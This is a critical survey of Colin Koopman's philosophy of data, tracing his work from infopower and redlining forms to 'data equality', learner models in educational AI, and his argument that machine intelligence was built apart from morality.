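D'Cruz admires the account of infopower but doubts Koopman's claim that we live under a "data episteme". Foucault used "episteme" for the conditions that determine what can count as knowledge, and he insisted that a culture has only one at a time. D'Cruz accepts that data affect how people produce knowledge, but he sees little evidence of so deep a change and suspects that Koopman is using the word loosely. Koopman's replies in Syndicate don't mention this objection, but he says there that philosophers shouldn't assume a single system of knowledge governs a whole field, which suggests an answer. That makes his claim more believable, but it also means D'Cruz was right that he uses "episteme" loosely.

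A more basic question is whether infopower is a separate kind of power. A review in *Contemporary Political Theory*, *How we became our data* (2020), mentions rival terms including "noopolitics", "datapower" and "#datapolitik". In Syndicate, the political theorist Jennifer Forestal argues that infopower looks a lot like sovereign power, because forms also forbid things. For example, in August 2020 the University of Virginia required students to take a coronavirus test before returning, but the website for ordering one left some states, including New Jersey, off its list. Until 2016, applicants using the Common Application, a shared form for American colleges, had to choose "male" or "female" before they could continue.

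Koopman replies that the two powers work differently, since sovereign power ultimately relies on physical violence and a form doesn't. This is a reasonable distinction between methods, and he is right that we need separate concepts to study how the two combine. But he also says in the book that infopower doesn't use prohibition or permission at all, and Forestal's examples count against that. A student who can't order the test can't return to campus, whatever the website's designers intended.

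Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson, who directs the Critical Genealogies Workshop with Koopman, questions his method. Koopman distinguishes infopower from discipline and biopower by comparing definitions, but from newer rival concepts by pointing to its history. She worries that comparing definitions assumes Foucault's concepts apply to the United States in the 1920s, the sort of assumption Koopman tells others to test. He answers that a genealogist needs both definitions and history, and that he kept asking during the research whether the older concepts would be enough. He says they explained some of what he found but missed many of the most important functions of the paperwork.

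Smith wonders whether birth certificates and appraisal forms look like early information technology only because we know what came later. Koopman doesn't address this in his reply, although his research contains a good answer. The director of the Census Bureau was already calling for registration "upon uniform lines" in 1903, so the wish for standardized data existed at the time.

Forestal and Corey McCall, who had reviewed *Pragmatism as Transition*, both ask why people go along with infopower so willingly. Forestal draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought citizens of democracies love equality enough to accept restrictions that apply to everybody. She suggests that social media profiles appeal to us partly because they make everyone look alike. Koopman points out that a uniform format can produce very unequal results. Redlining, for example, worked because every house had to have a racial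 classification.

McCall thinks the book neglects desire, since many people work hard on their online profiles and want the attention. Koopman agrees that people take an active part, and says he meant to convey this with the book's first sentence, "We are swaddled in data." A baby doesn't ask to be swaddled but soon demands it. He would still rather study what people do with their data than what they want, and considers the role of desire a question for further research. But whether people use a format because they like it or because they have no alternative matters in practice to someone trying to change it.

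Koopman concedes to Forestal that the least developed part of the book is its discussion of what to do about infopower. In the book, he directs his criticism mainly at the engineers and designers who create formats. Forestal wants to include the people who use them every day, such as professors who fill in forms to evaluate students and job candidates. Koopman agrees, and adds that formats are often easier to change than algorithms. Someone who can't code can still explain what is wrong with a drop-down menu for gender and what options it should list.

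## Later work on equality in data and on artificial intelligence

After *How We Became Our Data*, Koopman began to argue that people are entitled to equality from the systems that record them. This work is the pragmatist half of the genealogical pragmatism he set out in 2011.

### Institutions, algorithms and formats

*The Political Theory of Data* (Koopman 2021, in print 2022) returns to redlining and separates the institutions, algorithms and formats behind it. Most political theorists have looked only at the institutions. Elizabeth Anderson argues for racial integration, and Jonathan Kaplan and Andrew Valls argue for reparations, but all three rely on what federal agencies did, above all the Federal Housing Administration. Koopman agrees that the agencies matter but thinks this approach leaves out the techniques that turned a neighborhood's racial makeup into a lower valuation.

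One technique was an algorithm, worked out on paper with simple arithmetic. The administration's 1938 manual contained a form for valuing a property, and part of the score for location depended on whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby. Frederick Babcock had proposed a similar method in a 1924 textbook, and just over ten years later he was the administration's chief underwriter. The valuations were also partly self-fulfilling, because buyers, sellers and agents came to expect what appraisers predicted, and prices followed. Lenders therefore seemed to be responding to the market.

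Surveyors collected the racial data that the arithmetic needed. A 1935 federal manual for property surveys includes "Form B", which recorded up to 29 pieces of information about each dwelling. Box N offered three choices for the race of the household: white, Negro or other. If anyone in the household apart from a servant was not white, the surveyor had to assign the whole household to that person's race, so a white man and his black wife counted as a black household. The form didn't record occupation or education, so later users of the survey could sort households by race but not by these.

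Koopman's general argument comes from computer science. He uses "formats" to mean what Niklaus Wirth called data structures in his 1976 textbook *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. An algorithm can process only data that already have some structure, so anyone who studies the politics of algorithms has to study formats too.

Koopman also claims that formats are political independently of any later use of the data. He compares them to guns, which are political because they are very good for killing and little else. His examples don't quite support the claim. He asks readers to add up the hours women spend changing their names across dozens of bureaucracies after marriage or divorce, and to subtract the hours men spend. But women have to do this work because the bureaucracies use the names. The example does show that a format can burden people unequally without an algorithm or anyone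 intending it, which is enough for most of what Koopman wants to say.

In a note, he adds that formatting is neither good nor bad in itself. Only particular formats have good or bad effects, so he needs a way to tell the good formats from the bad ones.

### Galton and Du Bois

In *From Galton's Pride to Du Bois's Pursuit*, Koopman (2023) looks for one by comparing two early users of printed forms. Francis Galton, the English scientist who founded eugenics, opened a laboratory at a London health exhibition in 1884. Visitors paid threepence for tests of their eyesight, reaction time, arm span and force of blow. Galton took 17 measurements of each of 9,337 people, gave them their results on a form and kept a carbon copy. The same year, he published a book of blank forms for recording ancestors' bodies, temperaments and illnesses, and offered £500 in prizes for the best family records. Koopman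 argues that Galton designed his forms to find inherited differences and assumed away the influence of people's surroundings.

W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and campaigner for racial equality, also used printed forms for a study of black Philadelphians, published in 1899. It included a table showing that a sample of them was more literate than the people of five European nations. For the Paris exposition of 1900, Du Bois and his team drew a bar chart comparing illiteracy among black Americans with that of nine countries. Romania, Serbia and Russia had more illiteracy, and Hungary had only slightly less. The comparison was evidence against blaming black illiteracy on race, because several white nations did no better.

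Koopman distinguishes between pursuing equality *with* data and pursuing it *within* data. Statisticians pursue equality with data when they use hiring or housing figures to prove discrimination. Equality within data concerns the records themselves, including which fields they have, which answers they allow and which facts stand in for others. Koopman thinks people can't reliably use data for equality unless they also look for inequality in the data, and he calls the aim "data equality".

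Du Bois's 1904 study of crime in Georgia, which Koopman mentions only briefly, is a better example of this than the Paris chart. The chart reports ordinary literacy rates, and its originality lay mostly in whom Du Bois counted and compared. In the Georgia study, he surveyed how people of different races perceived the justice system, which allowed them to dispute police decisions that a researcher who measures crime by arrests has already accepted.

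The same problem affects current software. Koopman cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who observes that people who test predictive policing programs for fairness often measure them against the crime rate, which partly reflects where the police choose to look. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes a similar loop in a tool that scores families for a social services agency in Pennsylvania. Families with high scores get more scrutiny, which produces more data and more chances for an alarm, even if the staff aren't prejudiced. Koopman concludes that neutral technology in an unequal society will reproduce the inequality, though he insists that the idea of data doesn't make this inevitable.

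### The 2023 interview

Koopman presented these views to a wider audience in March 2023 in *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom*, an interview in *The New York Times*. Although the headline is about freedom, he wanted to talk about equality at least as much. He told the interviewer, David Marchese, that people can't realistically opt out of data systems and that anything obligatory can become a source of inequality.

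Koopman called both words in "algorithmic fairness" too narrow. Focusing on algorithms leaves out data formats, and fairness, as he uses the term, requires only that a system follow the same procedure for everyone and avoid making existing inequalities worse. He also wants systems to take account of the different opportunities people have when they enter, which he calls "openness of opportunity". He understates the field's scope, because computer scientists who work on fairness also study biased data and unequal results. His better point is that companies turn off a faulty system and apologize, and then another one fails, a pattern he compares to whack-a-mole.

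Koopman would prefer general rules, and he thinks governments can write them. He said that industrial democracies already regulate highly specialized technologies, and gave the Food and Drug Administration's rules on medicines as his example. He called the problem "basically a tractable one". Regulators could, for instance, set different rules for gender data in schools, universities and hospitals.

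The comparison with medicines is a good answer to people who think data technology is too complicated to regulate, since medicines are regulated even though few patients understand them. But a drug company has to show that its product is safe and works for a particular condition. Regulators have no comparable test for equality, and Koopman said in the same interview that people still need to debate what equality requires.

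He was also suspicious of research funded by technology companies. He said much of the attention to algorithms comes from think tanks and institutes that these companies fund or helped to start, and he asked readers to imagine the leading research on environmental regulation coming from think tanks funded by oil companies. Such funding is a good reason to ask which questions researchers have neglected, especially as it may be cheaper for a company to adjust an algorithm than to rebuild its records. But it doesn't justify rejecting a particular finding, and Koopman gave no example of a finding that funding had distorted.

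### Equal treatment in *Data Equals*

*Data Equals* (Koopman 2025) develops these remarks into a theory. According to the University of Oregon, Koopman draws on Dewey, Du Bois and Anderson, who is known for arguing that equality is a relation between people. On this view, people are equals if nobody ranks above anybody else, whereas the more familiar view is that equality means having the same amount of something, such as income. Two colleagues on the same salary may still be unequal if only one can read the other's personnel file. In *Becoming Data Equals*, Botes (2026) explains that Koopman thinks equality requires institutions that let people deal with each other as equals, as well as fair shares and formal rights to participate.

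Koopman considers inequality a greater danger to democracy than the loss of privacy. Some people, for example, can't get recorded in the databases that confirm a right to work or to receive state assistance, and stronger privacy rules would not help them.

Koopman divides equal treatment into equitable entry and fair processing. Entry is equitable when people come into the system on equal terms. Processing is fair when an algorithm applies the same standard to everyone's data. Entry roughly corresponds to formats, and processing to algorithms.

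In the *Times* interview, Koopman mentioned mortgage lending as a case where fair procedure isn't enough, but he didn't develop the example. In an illustration with invented numbers, a bank gives applicants 40 points for an income of $60,000 and 4 points for each year of on-time mortgage payments, and it lends to anyone with at least 70 points. Two applicants each earn $60,000 and have paid for their housing on time for ten years. One bought a home with $40,000 from her parents. The other rents, because her parents had no money to give her after lenders refused them a mortgage. The bank's form has a field for mortgage payments but none for rent, so the homeowner scores 80 and qualifies, while the renter scores 40 and doesn't.

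| | Owner | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| Points for income | 40 | 40 |
| Points for payments on the form | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 40 |
| Decision | Loan | No loan |
| Total if the form also counts rent | 80 | 80 |

The bank applies the same rule to both women and doesn't ask either about her race or her parents. But the renter has to keep renting. After another five years of payments, the owner has 100 points and the renter still has 40, so the gap has grown from 40 points to 60. If the bank adds a field for rent worth the same 4 points a year, both women qualify from the start.

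Even with the new field, the renter still doesn't have $40,000, and if the bank also requires a down payment, she may have to save for years. Koopman told *The New York Times* that a fuller approach would be "reparative" toward historical inequalities, but it is much harder to see how a bank's form could do that. It might be fairer for the government to pay than the bank, and a bank that ignored savings altogether could leave the renter with a loan she can't repay. Equitable entry is most convincing when a format omits something plainly relevant, as this one omits rent, and gives less guidance when the inequality is in what people own.

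### Learner models

The longest case study in the book is about AI for personalized learning, meaning software that chooses lessons and exercises for each student. The software bases these choices on a learner model, a set of data about the student. Koopman examines these models with a method he calls format anatomy. As Botes describes it, he looks at which variables the designers chose, how they constructed them and what they left out.

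Some of the variables have weak scientific support. For example, designers still use "learning styles", the idea that some students learn best by seeing and others by listening. Psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to a supposed style helps anyone, so a program can adapt precisely to a student's style without improving her education.

Koopman mainly criticizes what he calls discretization, the assumption that each student is a separate unit with her own properties. Suppose three students solve a geometry problem together. One sees the solution, another explains it to the third, and the third writes it down. A database with one row per student can record three correct answers but not the explanation. Software that uses the database will then treat learning as something each student does alone, even if the teacher wants the class to work together.

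The assumption becomes more serious when the software relies on past performance. Suppose a girl changes schools and misses the lessons on fractions. Because her scores are low, the software gives her easier exercises, so she doesn't reach algebra when her classmates do. Her next test shows that she is behind, and the software uses that result to plan the following year. Botes describes this as a cycle in which separating learners affects their opportunities, and the unequal results are then used as evidence for separating them further.

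A well-designed program might instead notice the gap and teach the girl fractions. Analyzing a format can't settle whether personalized learning widens or narrows differences in achievement; that requires studies of real classrooms. Koopman's argument about relations depends less on the answer, because if software keeps students apart, they may learn more mathematics and still get less practice in dealing with each other as equals.

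He doesn't want schools to stop collecting data. He proposes "synechistic" data, which would record continuity and interaction between learners. The word comes from Peirce, whom he had left out of his 2006 account of pragmatism. Koopman also borrows a distinction from the education researchers Wise, Knight and Buckingham Shum, between using analytics to study collaborative learning and using them to improve it. Software that improved collaborative learning would take a group, a network or a shared task as its unit of analysis. In the geometry example, it might show the teacher that the same student always does the explaining, and the teacher could then rearrange the groups.

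### Reception and the question of criteria

Botes, who works at the University of Texas at Austin, finds the book more persuasive as a diagnosis than as a guide to design. She writes that the criteria for building and judging more equal systems "remain somewhat programmatic". She asks what would distinguish an egalitarian system for collaborative learning from ordinary surveillance under a more participatory name. She also thinks Koopman contrasts technologies of separation and technologies of collaboration too sharply, since many schools will need some of each.

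The point about surveillance is hard for Koopman to answer, because a record of who talks to whom and who helps whom can reveal more about a child than a list of test scores. Even if inequality is a greater danger than the loss of privacy, he still has to say how much privacy a school may give up to reduce it. Teachers also need to know whether a particular child can read, and data about groups can hide that.

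In 2023, Koopman described data as a "wild west" with little regulation. According to Botes, he argues in the book that the law often protects the largest technology companies, through legal immunities, broad trade secrecy, weak competition enforcement and poor oversight of product safety. This claim is more useful because it identifies rules that legislators could change. He combines regulation with education and the redesign of technology.

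Botes's review gets some of the book's publication details wrong. She names Oxford University Press as the publisher in her heading, gives the subtitle as "Democratic Equality in Data Design", and dates the book to 2024 in her references. The University of Chicago Press published it in 2025 as *Data Equals: Democratic Equality and Technological Hierarchy*. But her account of the argument fits the table of contents.

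In spring 2026, Koopman's *books and articles* page still listed reviews of *Data Equals* as forthcoming and encouraged readers to offer to write one. Koopman also listed three panels on the book that spring, at the Society for the Advancement of American Philosophy in March and at the Western Political Science Association and the American Philosophical Association's Pacific meeting in April. The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Carlos Montemayor wrote endorsements for the book, and Montemayor praised it for challenging the "idealized approach" of much current writing on the subject. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are weak evidence of how other philosophers will judge it.

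### Intelligence without morality

Koopman's most direct argument about AI is in *Artificing intelligence* (Koopman 2025), an article that first appeared online in December 2024. Koopman thinks machines can be intelligent, which many critics of AI try to disprove, but objects to the assumption that intelligence by itself will help with ethical and political problems. AI systems pass validated tests of intelligence and also produce biased and discriminatory results. Koopman argues that these two facts, which people often see as contradictory, are consistent because psychologists designed intelligence tests to measure intelligence separately from moral traits.

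His main example is Lewis Terman, an American psychologist who helped spread intelligence testing through schools in the 1920s. (Koopman notes in the paper on Galton that Du Bois was already criticizing racial bias in such tests in 1920.) In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its typed answers could pass for a person's. Koopman argues that decades of intelligence testing had made this idea viable, because people had grown used to treating intelligence as something a test could detect without regard to character. He considers "today's amoral AI" the result.

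It was sensible to concede that AI is intelligent, since critics who rely on machines' limits have had to keep revising their lists of what machines can't do. The history also helps explain why engineers could set out to build intelligence and leave ethics for later, but it explains less about why particular systems discriminate. Koopman's own work on formats implies that a policing program trained on biased arrest records would reproduce the bias even if nobody had invented the IQ test.

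"Amoral" is also too sweeping a description of current AI, because developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, though with mixed success. The origins of machine intelligence in the IQ test support the conclusion that a high score on an intelligence test is weak evidence of how a system will treat people. But by the standards of *Genealogy as Critique*, those origins can't show that AI is bad.
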